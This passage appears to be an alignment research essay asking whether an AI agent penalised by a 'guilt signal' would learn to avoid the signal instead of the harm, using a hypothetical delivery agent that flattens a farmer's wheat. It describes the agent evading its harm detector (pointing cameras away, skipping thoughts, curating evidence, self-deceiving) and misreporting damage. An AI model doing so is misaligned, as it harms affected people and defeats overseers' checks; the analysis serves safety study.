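Avoidance does eventually wear off in some experiments. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) discusses rodents that could jump a barrier to escape a shock due about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters switched off the shocks when the barrier first became available. The rodents still jumped faster and faster over the first 20 trials, and slowed down only many trials later. After 270 trials they were staying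 past the time when the shock used to arrive. In a temporal-difference model of the experiment, the simulated animal occasionally jumps late, finds that nothing bad happens, and is a little slower to jump next time.

Preemption could last longer with guilt than with these shocks. The experimenters had switched the shocks off, so each late jump gave the animal evidence that it was safe. The delivery agent still has its guilt signal and is still flattening the wheat. If it fails to look away and sees the field, the penalty gives it another reason to look away next time.

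Persistence can also protect good conduct, because an agent that always takes the road never finds out that its detector has broken or that the farmer is away. Animals can learn restraint too. Krypotos and colleagues describe experiments in which rats, which prefer the dark, stay in the light after getting a shock on entering a dark compartment. The animal experiments therefore support the claim that learners find and keep responses that prevent a penalty. But none of these responses harmed anyone, so the experiments do not show that learners prefer a response that leaves someone else worse off.

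Animals also learn some effective responses more easily than others. Rats learn to prevent a shock much faster when the required response is running than when it is moving their tails. This suggests that the agent's existing tendencies would affect whether it first learned to take the road or to look away.

### Whether the agent would find a way around its guilt

A rewarding way to preempt guilt makes no difference if the agent never tries it or thinks of it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner gives reasons to expect that it won't. He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, and that these need not be about reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to repeat thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", but need not start wanting activity in their reward circuits.

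Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI may later learn that the button produces reward. But its training has reinforced thoughts about rubbish, not about the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button.

Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an agent will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions fail in the real world. An AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so real agents have to leave most actions untried. If drugs on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, an algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would eventually send the agent there, but a person who has never tried the drugs isn't compelled to seek them out.

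On this view, the delivery agent might learn to avoid wheat and take no interest in its own guilt signal, as its designers hoped. Every penalty so far has followed a ruined crop, and learning has weakened the thoughts that led the agent into the field. The agent has never crossed with its cameras pointed at the sky, so nothing has reinforced that behaviour.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward without using a world model to plan. In the essay itself, he wrote that he had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over, though the design would affect which values developed. The writer gwern disagreed, arguing to Turner that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization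 target*.

Even if Turner is right that agents rarely seek rewards they have never experienced, the delivery agent could easily experience a crossing without guilt. The drugs in his example are a long way off, whereas a wet field is full of mud, so sooner or later the agent will cross with a dirty lens, expect a penalty and not get one. Learning will then strengthen whatever it did beforehand, which might include leaving the lens dirty. Turner accepts the general point, since he expects that an AI that hit its reward button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing it would do. Designers can't keep the cameras out of the delivery agent's control in the same way, because it has to be able to move them.

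An agent that can forecast its own guilt may not need an accident to learn how to avoid it. People often avoid dangers that have never hurt them, because they have seen someone else get hurt or heard a warning. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first learned to sort arbitrary symbols into two groups. The experimenters then paired one symbol with a shock, and participants later pressed a button to avoid shocks when they saw other symbols from its group, although no shock had ever followed those. Similarly, the delivery agent could learn on one occasion that its detector depends on the cameras and on another that pictures of the sky contain no wheat. Its world model could combine the two facts before the agent had ever crossed with its cameras raised.

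Whether the agent acts on this idea depends on how its planner scores it. If the planner traces the plan as far as "crop ruined" and then relies on the learned estimate of −7, crossing with the cameras raised scores 10 − 1 − 7 = 2, and the agent takes the road. If the planner instead predicts whether the guilt signal will fire and puts the chance at 0.1, the same plan scores 8.2, and the agent crosses the field. Turner's objection is a reason to expect the first planner to spare the crop, at least until muddy trips erode the estimate. It gives little reason to expect this of the second, which in effect includes a forecast of its own reward in the plan.

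Foresight could also restrain the agent. Turner argues that an AI that cares about clearing rubbish would refuse to press its reward button if it foresaw that doing so would make it care about the button instead. Similarly, Byrnes writes in *Perils* that he refuses to try cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, which he calls deliberate incomplete exploration. A delivery agent that cared about the farmer's wheat would have the same kind of reason to keep its cameras on the field, since looking away would lead to more damage and could weaken its concern.

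But an agent uses foresight to pursue whatever it already wants. An agent that mainly wanted quick deliveries could foresee that every look at flattened wheat would make it less willing to take the short route. It might then look away to protect its preference for speed. Byrnes notes that, from the programmer's point of view, deliberate incomplete exploration is good when it preserves desires the programmer likes and bad when it prevents the correction of desires the programmer dislikes.

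The order in which the agent learns therefore matters. If it came to care about the wheat before it understood its detector, foresight could help to preserve that concern. *Perils* discusses a similar, hopeful idea from the researcher John Wentworth, that the desire designers intend is simpler than one tied to the details of training, and that the system can be kept from moving on to the more complicated one. Byrnes is sceptical because he thinks an AI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since getting caught is directly connected to another person's visible annoyance. The same worry applies to the part of the guilt signal that responds to blame, because the delivery agent can learn about the farmer's angry phone call more easily than about the farmer's loss.

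## Looking away and not thinking it through

The delivery agent can keep its cameras on the field and still fail to consider the farmer. Its planner chooses which thoughts to pursue as well as which routes to take, so it can skip the question of whether a plan would hurt anyone. The agent then never reaches the answer that would trigger the guilt signal. It will occasionally clip a gatepost if it points its cameras at the sky, but it may face no penalty for leaving a thought unfinished.

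### How an unpleasant ending stops a line of thought

Byrnes explains how this could happen in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*. Valence is his term for how good or bad a thought seems overall, which determines whether the thought persists. In his model, a thought's valence is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

Suppose someone wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. They hold the end of the plan in mind ("and then the coconut is open") and search for a beginning that could lead there. Because they want the coconut open, the ending adds positive value to every half-formed idea, which keeps them searching.

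Suppose an engineer tries to work out how their own widget design might fail. They have to keep imagining that the widget fails, which would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work. This makes every thought in the search less appealing, including the useful ones, so the engineer avoids starting or gives up at the first excuse. Byrnes thinks this is why people seldom look for flaws in their own plans. Organisations often give the job to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail and so have no trouble thinking about how it might. Byrnes presents all this as one possible model and supports it with everyday examples rather than experiments.

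In the model, the delivery agent's choice depends on whether the ruined crop appears in a plan or in a question. The quick trip is worth 10, the road is worth 6, and the value function has learned an estimate of −7 for "crop ruined". If the ruined crop appears in the plan ("cut across the field and flatten the wheat"), the plan scores 10 − 7 = 3, so the planner discards it and takes the road. If the ruined crop appears in a question, such as "could this route ruin someone's crop?", the question scores 2 − 7 = −5, even if the agent places a value of 2 on careful planning. The planner then discards the question, and the plan to cross the field keeps its score of 10.

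A learned aversion to ruining crops can save the wheat if it leads the planner to drop a harmful plan. But if the planner stops examining the plan instead, it may go ahead and ruin the wheat. Guilt restrains an agent only if the agent thinks far enough ahead to connect the plan with the harm.

Some checks persist because skipping them has bad consequences for whoever skips them. *Valence & Beliefs* points out that most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since they would get wet if they were wrong. The delivery agent would likewise learn to check a route for ditches, because it can't make deliveries with its van in a ditch. But flattening wheat has no bad consequences for the agent unless the guilt signal fires later.

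Suppose that thinking the route through always reveals the harm, carries a penalty of 1 for unpleasantness, and leads the agent to take the road. The agent then gets 6 − 1 = 5. If it skips the thought and crosses, it gets 10 − 8p, where p is the chance that guilt fires anyway. Thinking the route through is better only when p is above 0.625, whereas pointing the cameras at the sky stopped being worthwhile once p reached 0.375. A detector that caught half of all wrongs would therefore stop this agent from pointing its cameras at the sky, but the agent would still avoid thinking the route through.

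### How people plan around losses

Psychologists have measured something similar in people. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how people plan when there are too many possible paths to consider them all. A sequence of eight choices between two options, for example, has 256 paths. The researchers suspected that people reduce this number by abandoning any path on which they meet a large loss, and called this pruning.

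Their 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen and moved between them with two keys. Every box led to two others, and each move won or lost a fixed amount of money. After learning the map and the payoffs, the volunteers planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. On half the trials, they had to enter their last few moves together, without feedback. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, and some won 140. A few cost 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on which of three groups the volunteer was in.

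These large losses often lay on the way to the large gain. From one starting box, for example, the best three-move path through the loss also collected the 140 pence, while the best path that avoided it lost 20 pence overall.

| Large loss | Total through the loss | Total avoiding it | Cost of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | +50 | −20 | 70 |

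The researchers found no difference between the groups in the tendency to prune, even though pruning cost some groups more than others. People therefore did not prune only when it was harmless, and those for whom it cost the most lost the most income. They could sometimes resist pruning when the problem was short. With only three moves to plan, volunteers accepted a 70-pence loss to reach the gain behind it. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

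To estimate how often people stopped thinking, Huys and colleagues fitted a model in which

value of a move = its payoff + (1 − k) × value of the best next move

Here k is the chance that the planner stops looking ahead and counts all later outcomes as zero. The model fitted best when k had one value after large losses and another everywhere else. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated k was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. A path that loses 20, loses 100 and then wins 140 has a total of +20, but a planner who stops at the large loss with probability 0.6, and never stops elsewhere, values the path at −20 − 100 + 0.4 × 140 = −64.

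People could also have avoided these paths simply because they disliked losses more than they liked gains. The researchers tested this by using a model that could weight gains and losses differently, and they still found pruning.

Later experiments have repeated the main result. In *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) gave the task to 30 people with depression and 31 without. Both groups pruned, and the healthy group's chance of stopping at a large loss was around 0.6. The 2012 experiment had found more pruning in people with more symptoms of mild low mood, but this one did not. In *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found a lower chance of stopping in healthy participants, 0.36 on average. People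 who pruned more won fewer points. In some rounds, participants breathed through a mask that made breathing harder. The mask made them anxious but did not increase pruning overall, which suggests that a bad outcome inside the plan affects pruning more than feeling bad while planning does.

*The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning* (2017), a brain-imaging experiment, linked pruning to activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex and distinguished this activity from that related to planning and valuing in general. That fits the idea of a separate reflex, but there are other explanations for why people skip branches. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* produces human-like pruning with a planner that spends its effort where further thought should be most useful. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities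 and probability discounting* found that people also skipped outcomes that were merely unlikely. A delivery agent might likewise ignore the wheat because it thought the field was probably fallow. This would be a planning error and not preemption, since the prospect of guilt would play no part in it.

If anything, these experiments suggest that a guilty planner that stopped thinking early would be less likely to do wrong. The volunteers stopped after counting the loss and neglected the gain beyond it. Suppose crossing the field brings a mild guilt penalty of 3 and then a delivery worth 10. A full calculation gives 7, which beats the road. A planner that stopped at the penalty with probability 0.6 would value the crossing at −3 + 0.4 × 10 = 1 and take the road, so the penalty would deter it more than its designers intended.

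If the agent collects its reward for the delivery a week before the farmer calls, though, stopping at the penalty removes none of the gain, and a planner with a short horizon may never reach the call. Pruning could also harm the farmer after the damage is done. Reporting the loss and arranging payment come after "crop ruined" in any plan, so a planner that stopped there would not work out how to make amends.

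The losses in these experiments were all money, and the person doing the planning bore them. The volunteers had learned exactly where the losses were, and symbols on the screen reminded them which boxes led to one. Nobody could gain by not finding out that a move would hurt someone else. The experiments show that a bad outcome can interrupt human planning, but not that people stop planning before they find out about a harm they would feel guilty for.

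### Avoiding a thought before having it

An agent can miss the harm altogether only if it turns away before "crop ruined" comes to mind. This looks paradoxical, because the planner apparently has to recognise the thought of the farmer's loss to avoid it, and by then it has had the thought.

*Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood* (Dayan and Huys, 2008) describes a simulation in which a model can avoid unpleasant thoughts by breaking them off. The simulation was built to study depression and treated thoughts as steps from one state of mind to the next. The model had 800 internal states, neither pleasant nor unpleasant in themselves, and 200 outcomes, half pleasant and half unpleasant. Temporal-difference learning gave each internal state a value based on where it usually led. When a train of thought reached a state with a negative value, the model sometimes broke it off and restarted somewhere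 else at random. The more negative the value, the more often this happened.

The model could therefore steer away from an outcome without representing it on that occasion, as long as it had learned to attach a warning to an earlier thought. After a few trips that ended in guilt, the delivery agent could attach such a warning to "wheat" or even "the farm on the hill", and it would no longer need to have the painful thought each time.

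The simulation also underestimated how bad the bad states of its own mind were, because it visited them less often and had fewer chances to find out. Lavalley and colleagues raise a similar possibility about people. Their participants with methamphetamine use disorder pruned more and later remembered the large losses less well than the other payoffs, and the researchers note that people who avoid a move get less practice at remembering the loss it brings. The delivery agent might likewise learn to avoid thinking about the wheat without ever learning how much of it the van destroys.

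An early warning can fade, however, as the estimate for "crop ruined" did on the muddy trips. If the value function treats each interrupted thought as an ordinary outcome worth zero, the warning on "the farm on the hill" weakens until the agent thinks as far as the ruined crop and the guilt signal restores the warning, so the agent would face the harm from time to time. If the value function instead learns nothing from an interrupted thought, the warning stays in place. Dayan and Huys considered both rules and mostly used the second. A designer who wanted the agent to keep returning to uncomfortable subjects would prefer the first.

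So far the agent has learned its warnings from harms it already knows about. *Valence & Beliefs* describes a broader kind of warning that could cover new harms. People learn over a lifetime that taking a good argument against a belief seriously may lead them to doubt the belief. If they dislike that doubt, such arguments become unappealing before they read them, so they can avoid an argument without knowing what it says. Similarly, the delivery agent could learn that checking routes for damage tends to end badly. It might then skip the check on a new route without knowing whether the danger there was to wheat, lambs or a garden wall.

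A warning this broad interferes with the agent's work. If the agent avoids every thought about whether a route is safe to drive, it will get stuck in ditches, and it will learn from the lost deliveries to start checking again. A narrower warning interferes less but doesn't cover unfamiliar harms. The first time the van puts a beehive at risk, thoughts about beehives have never led to guilt, so the agent may think the plan through and see the harm clearly.

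To do better than this, the agent would have to skip thoughts about a field only when crossing it would do damage. Some part of the agent would then already have to distinguish harmful crossings from harmless ones, which is the knowledge the avoidance is supposed to keep out, even if that information never reached the planner as a thought about the farmer. If designers could find that knowledge, they could in principle connect the trigger detector to it.

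### When attention is not a choice

People sometimes dwell on things they would much rather not think about, which Byrnes raises as an exception to his own model. In *Valence & Beliefs* he describes a parent whose child has missed a curfew, and who stares out of the window imagining an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. Each thought is horrible, and the parent doesn't secretly want any of them to be true. If people simply dropped thoughts with negative valence, the parent would be thinking about something else.

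Byrnes's explanation is involuntary attention, which captures thought whether or not attending is rewarding. In the simplest case, an itchy arm, he thinks the itch signal travels to the brainstem, which then acts directly on the brain's attention pathways, bypassing the system that learns from reward. The itch restricts which thoughts are possible, so a person can still throw out an unpleasant thought about the itch, but the next thought will be about the itch too. He thinks anxiety also holds attention this way, on the anxious feeling and whatever seems to be causing it.

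If guilt held attention like this, the delivery agent could not protect its plan by dropping the question "could this ruin the wheat?", because its next thought would also be about the wheat. Eventually it would connect the damage with the route, and the plan to cross the field would lose its high score.

Many people have lain awake over something cruel they said, so human guilt plausibly works this way sometimes. However, extending Byrnes's account from anxiety to guilt is an inference, and research on rumination supports it only indirectly. According to *Inhibition of negative content*, people's tendency to ruminate is related to how well they can shut out negative material, but nobody knows which causes which. Difficulty shutting it out might cause rumination, as Byrnes's account would suggest. There is also some evidence that rumination causes the difficulty, since telling people to ruminate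 seems to make them worse at shutting things out. None of this research is about guilt in particular, and it gives no reason to think that everyone who does wrong ruminates about it.

Some brooding may be voluntary. Byrnes counts attention as voluntary whenever the reward system drives it, even if the person wishes it didn't. Someone might return to an old wrong because feeling bad about it lets them see themselves as conscientious. From the outside, this would look much like being unable to stop. A designer who copied this kind of brooding by rewarding an agent for dwelling on its misdeeds might get an agent that dwells on them and keeps committing them.

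To copy the involuntary kind, a designer would need a mechanism that restricts the planner's thoughts and that the value function cannot overrule. The mechanism would have to start early, at a glimpse of green rows or a half-formed suspicion, because an agent that became preoccupied only after working out the whole harm would already have done the thinking. It would also have to keep the agent's thoughts on the wheat and what could be done about it, because a driver who can't stop imagining an angry farmer at the door may spend the night planning an alibi.

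Even then, the mechanism would work only once something had triggered it. An agent could avoid the trigger, just as people who can't ignore an itch can stop buying the woollen jumpers that cause it. An agent averse to these episodes would have more reason to hand the route to a driver less troubled by guilt.

The designer also has to decide when the mechanism should release the agent's attention. An agent that never stopped thinking about one flattened row would not deliver anything, and might overlook the next farmer. Releasing its attention when the farmer has been paid would encourage repair. But the mechanism can only respond to what the agent registers. If it released the agent's attention as soon as the agent believed the wheat would recover, the agent would have a new incentive to believe that, whether or not it was true.

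## Whether the agent can deceive itself

The delivery agent can have an incentive to believe that the wheat will recover without being able to believe it. Self-deception means acting or thinking so as to end up with a more comfortable belief than the evidence supports. If the agent could adopt such a belief at will, it could watch itself flatten the wheat and still believe the rows were standing, so it would have no need to raise its cameras or leave a thought unfinished.

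### Why the agent can't believe whatever it likes

*Valence & Beliefs* describes how someone who believed whatever felt good might spend all day opening an empty wallet, each time expecting to find it full of cash. Byrnes thinks people don't do this because the brain learns beliefs and choices differently. Reward trains choices, while beliefs come from self-supervised learning, in which the world model predicts upcoming sensory input and updates when its predictions are wrong. Seeing the empty wallet therefore changes the belief that it is full, whether or not the person wants the belief to change.

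The same would hold for a delivery agent built this way. If its world model predicts standing wheat behind the van and the rear camera shows flattened wheat, the error trains the world model to predict flattened wheat. The guilt signal that follows trains the value function, making crossing less attractive, but does not train the world model to expect standing wheat next time.

A reader of Byrnes's 2024 work on social instincts asked him why the brain doesn't find a way to avoid the pain of thinking that someone else is about to suffer. The reader imagined being the brain's optimiser just after such a thought. The optimiser could try to disconnect the thought "she feels pain" from one's own pain, or disconnect the earlier thoughts that led there, so that the conclusion never came up. The reader suggested that brains don't do this because the knowledge behind those thoughts is useful. For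 example, a security expert whose training lets them foresee someone's pain would have to give up a good salary to lose the foresight. But the reader also noted that this answer implies people who learned a dull trade for its high wages would forget the trade once the wages collapsed, which doesn't seem to happen.

Byrnes agreed that people often avoid thinking about a suffering friend, but he thought the question gave the optimiser more options than it has. A person can't teleport, even if doing so would bring more reward, and can't choose to unlearn a mathematical concept because it leads to unpleasant conclusions. He also wrote in the same discussion that someone who knows Sally is unhappy basically can't think that she is happy, at least not directly.

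The two answers matter to the farmer because they differ on whether the delivery agent will keep knowing that its wheels crush wheat. If only useful knowledge were safe from being forgotten, the agent might well forget this, since knowing it does nothing for deliveries. If Byrnes is right, the agent will keep or relearn even this useless knowledge as long as its cameras keep showing crushed wheat.

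### Choosing the evidence

That last condition matters because the agent decides where its cameras point. Byrnes calls this a loophole. The world model learns from sensory input, and a person's choices affect what they look at, what they read and whom they talk to.

His example is someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't will themselves to believe it, but they can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, all of which could be true, and avoid thinking too hard about what they are doing. Their world model will then form the belief by its usual methods, and the belief will be sincere.

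The delivery agent could do something similar without aiming at a false belief. Suppose flattened wheat recovers after 30 of every 100 crossings. Two weeks after each crossing, the agent passes the gate of the field, where it can see a few rows. It drives in and inspects the rest if those rows look green, but drives on if they look brown, because an inspection would probably be unpleasant. The rows by the gate are green in all 30 cases where the wheat recovers, and in 10 of the 70 where it doesn't. The agent therefore inspects the field 40 times and finds healthy wheat 30 times. A world model that generalised from those inspections would put the chance of recovery at 75% instead of 30%.

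This can change what the agent does. Suppose the trigger detector reads the agent's belief and multiplies the penalty of 8 by the believed chance that the crop is ruined. With an accurate belief of 0.7, crossing the field is worth 10 − 0.7 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent takes the road, which is worth 6. With the belief of 0.25 that it got from its inspections, crossing is worth 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8, so it crosses.

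A more careful world model would account for the agent having inspected only the promising fields. But nothing forces the model to do this, because the agent doesn't inspect the fields that would prove the model wrong.

People sometimes avoid evidence like this when the stakes are very high. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, cite research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, who tend to be optimistic about their chances but reluctant to take the test. The researchers caution that such field evidence can't establish that wishful thinking caused the optimism.

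Byrnes expects that future AI will also be prone to motivated reasoning, in which desires shape beliefs, but he suggests this may not matter much.

### World models that predict the senses or the reward

How well prediction protects the agent from comfortable beliefs depends on what engineers train its world model to predict. Dreamer and MuZero, two well-known designs for agents that plan with a learned model, differ in what that model learns to predict. Neither has a guilt signal, so any conclusion about how they would handle guilt is an inference from how they learn.

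Dreamer combines a world model with a critic and an actor like those in the models of animal avoidance. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the third version, the world model compresses what the agent senses into an internal description, often called a hidden state, and predicts future hidden states and rewards. It also has to rebuild the original image from the hidden state. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that this forces all the information about an observation to pass through the hidden state. Dreamer remains in use, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), which concerns drone control, treats it as a representative framework.

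An agent of this kind has little freedom to misrepresent what it sees. If its camera shows flattened wheat but its hidden state omits the damage, the image rebuilt from that state will be wrong, and training will correct the error. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) explains that the second version of Dreamer keeps the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so the agent's preferences can't directly change the model's representations. This protection is incomplete because one crushed row may fill only a few pixels, so omitting it would cause only a small error.

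*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, whose model is trained only to predict reward, value and policy (which actions its search will favour). The model's hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the world, or contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that MuZero's reward predictions are trained on the rewards it actually received, so training would correct wishful overestimates. The greater risk is that the model leaves things out. Suppose a delivery agent with a model like MuZero's always crosses the wheat fields with its cameras raised, and the farmer never calls. Ruined and healthy fields then lead to the same rewards, so the model can predict rewards without distinguishing them. The agent would have no belief about whether the wheat was standing, rather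 than a false belief that it was.

The gap between the MuZero-like and Dreamer-like designs could widen if the trigger detector read the agent's hidden state instead of its cameras. A MuZero-like model that never represented the farmer's loss would never set off the penalty. It would also correctly predict no penalty, so it would have no error to learn from. A model that represented the loss and predicted the penalty would be equally accurate, so training on reward alone would not favor it over the first model, which is simpler. A Dreamer-like model would at least have to account for the flattened rows whenever they appeared on camera.

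MuZero's training therefore leaves more room than Dreamer's for convenient gaps in the world model. But a Dreamer-like agent could still choose its evidence. *Dream to Fly* (2025), which applies Dreamer to drones, describes training the world model on random snippets of stored episodes, and random sampling can't add what the agent never recorded. The second version of Dreamer also started its imagined sequences from states in the world model's training data, so an agent that rarely looked at ruined fields would rarely imagine being in one. MuZero's model can be biased too, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes when comparing MuZero with a program that plans from a game's known rules.

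### When a comfortable belief is worth having

In 2005, the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed a theory of "optimal expectations", in which some self-deception is rational. People enjoy looking forward to good things and dread bad ones, so optimistic beliefs make them feel better now but also lead them to make worse decisions. According to the theory, people hold the beliefs that best balance these two effects.

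Engelmann and colleagues built a model on this idea, adding that distorting a belief takes mental effort. In simplified notation, the model gives

b\* = b − A / (M + 2λ)

Here b is the probability of a bad outcome given the evidence, and b\* is the probability the person comes to believe. A is the anxiety they would feel if certain of the bad outcome, M is the prize for an accurate belief, and λ measures how hard the belief is to distort. Clearer evidence makes λ larger.

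Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a bad outcome at 0.8, with A = 1, M = 2 and λ = 1. The person will settle on 0.8 − 1/4 = 0.55. Lowering the belief by the first 0.1 removes 0.1 of anxiety, while the expected loss of prize money and the effort together come to only 0.02. Each further reduction of the same size adds more to that total, and the person stops at 0.55 because going lower would add more than it removes in anxiety. If accuracy were worth nothing to them (M = 0), they would go down to 0.3.

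If the formula were applied to the delivery agent, with anticipated guilt in place of anxiety, M would be how much the agent benefits from knowing the truth about the wheat. The formula doesn't include the farmer's loss. The agent would keep accurate beliefs about ditches, where M is large, and comfortable beliefs about wheat, where M is close to zero.

### Experiments on wishful thinking

Engelmann and colleagues tested the theory by giving people a reason to fear one of two answers to a simple question. In their first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, one of the two directions meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect whether they were shocked, and they could win money for accuracy, so the best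 strategy was to report what they saw. Three online experiments replaced the shock with the loss of money participants had received at the start.

| Participants | Threat | What they had to judge | Drop in accuracy when the truth was bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one pattern | 4 percentage points |
| 221 | Losing money | Tilt of one pattern | 17 percentage points |
| 426 | Losing money | Overall tilt of eight patterns | 4 percentage points |
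| 407 | Losing money | Whether more of 100 dots were red or blue | 8 percentage points |

Across all four, people were right 78.1% of the time when the correct answer was safe and 69.8% when it was threatening. Guessing would have given 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance.

The experiments provide better evidence that wishful thinking exists than that people weigh its costs. Raising the prize for accuracy by as much as 200 times did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. People cared about the money, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made them more anxious, but not significantly more wishful.

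Clearer evidence reduced wishful thinking. In the shock experiment, the drop in accuracy was about 2 percentage points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest. In the dot experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Those who always counted showed little wishful thinking and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. A larger prize also reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted. To fit these results, the researchers proposed a revised model in which self-deception carries no penalty up to a limit set by the evidence and is impossible beyond it.

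Participants in the shock experiment couldn't choose which pattern to look at, so selecting evidence doesn't easily explain the result. Byrnes's model suggests another explanation, though he doesn't discuss these experiments. When a brief flash is compatible with both "left" and "right", sensory input rules out neither, so the less frightening thought is more likely to persist. If so, training a world model to predict sensory input would prevent only the beliefs that the input clearly contradicts.

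An agent could therefore combine the two methods, first keeping the evidence vague and then interpreting it favorably. If the delivery agent saw the field through a muddy lens, a pale strip might look like either crushed wheat or bare soil. The agent would have a reason to leave the lens dirty and to conclude that the strip was soil.

The participants feared for themselves and had done nothing wrong, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about guilt. But they suggest that penalties matter more than rewards. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the researchers described the same payments either as losses or as gains. When the news was bad, people were about 14 percentage points less accurate in the loss version and about 5 points more accurate in the gain version. A guilt signal is a penalty, so it resembles the loss version, which produced wishful thinking.

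### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception helps people deceive others. A liar may hesitate or look nervous, and someone who believes their own false story is less likely to show these signs. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who hid some facts and motives from themselves. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson apply this kind of reasoning widely in *The Elephant in the Brain*. They argue, for example, that people's ignorance of why they laugh needs a special explanation, because people understand why they flinch.

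Byrnes rejects the theory, although he accepts that motivated reasoning is real and important. He thinks people start out ignorant of everything, and the evolutionary purpose of laughter is harder to work out than the purpose of flinching. He also doubts that evolution could make people confused about one chosen subject. He compares this to asking a programmer to edit an image classifier's training code so that the classifier ends up confused specifically about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres. No change to the code could single out those tyres, because the classifier learns about them from outside data. If the cortex learns everything from scratch, as Byrnes believes, the genome likewise can't single out a subject for people to be confused about.

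This second argument depends on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, which many evolutionary psychologists dispute. It also doesn't rule out an agent learning the same trick. Suppose the delivery agent gets a reward when people accept its account of a trip, and the shop checks its records whenever a farmer complains. The agent could discover that "I have no record of any damage" works best when it is true. It would then have a second reason not to look at the field, even though no one designed it to be ignorant about wheat. Engelmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people deceived themselves because they wanted to be persuasive, so humans seem to have this motive, whatever its evolutionary origin.

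### Knowing about the harm without feeling guilty

The agent can also know exactly what happened to the wheat and still get no penalty. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to someone's suffering:

- The observer isn't thinking about the sufferer.
- The observer is thinking about the sufferer, but not in a way that sets off the innate detectors for people. They might be looking at a deformity instead of the face, or see the sufferer as a kind of automaton.
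- The observer sees the sufferer as an enemy, which reverses the sign of the reward.
- The observer sees the sufferer as unimportant, which weakens the response without switching it off.
- The observer thinks the sufferer is doing fine.

Byrnes argues that people have a motive to bring about all five, because sympathy with suffering is unpleasant. It is natural to infer that the same applies to guilt where the guilt signal depends on sympathy, but this is an inference.

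Learning from the senses protects mainly against the last of these. If the agent wrongly believes the farmer is doing fine, seeing an unpaid bill or an empty barn could correct it. But no camera image can show that the farmer is important, so the agent could correctly predict every detail of the farmer's year and still treat the farmer as a minor obstacle.

Feelings can also affect how an agent categorizes the facts it knows. *Valence & Beliefs* argues that the brain categorizes things partly by how good or bad they seem. In Byrnes's invented example, a person who likes religion and dislikes Scientology tends to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. The delivery agent might likewise represent every flattened stalk accurately but classify the strip as a track rather than as damage. A Dreamer-like model could reconstruct the image equally well under either label.

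Byrnes's list overlaps with a better-known one by the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do things they would normally condemn without condemning themselves. Three of Bandura's eight mechanisms roughly match the five ways on Byrnes's list.

| Byrnes: why sympathy fails | Closest mechanism in Bandura | Delivery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about the sufferer | Disregarding the consequences | Never considers who owns the field |
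| Not seeing a person | Dehumanisation | Treats the farmer as a source of phone calls |
| Seeing an enemy | Blaming the victim | Decides that the farmer planted there to block the van |
| Seeing someone unimportant | Dehumanisation, in part | Decides that so small a farm doesn't matter |
| Believing the sufferer is fine | Minimising the consequences | Concludes that the wheat will recover |

Bandura counted disregarding, minimising and distorting the consequences as one mechanism. Dehumanisation and blame both concern the victim, as does most of Byrnes's list. Bandura's remaining mechanisms concern the act and who is responsible for it. The delivery agent might, as people do, justify the act by a worthy purpose (the parcel contained medicine), give it a harmless name (it only "used the verge"), compare it with something worse (tractors do more damage), say that it was following orders (the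 shop set the deadline), or point out that everyone took part (other vans cross the field too).

These extra mechanisms matter more for guilt than for sympathy, because guilt also depends on who caused the loss. An agent could recognise the whole loss, and even feel the machine equivalent of pity, but decide that the shop was to blame. A guilt signal needs a record of who caused each harm, and the agent could get that record wrong in its own favour.

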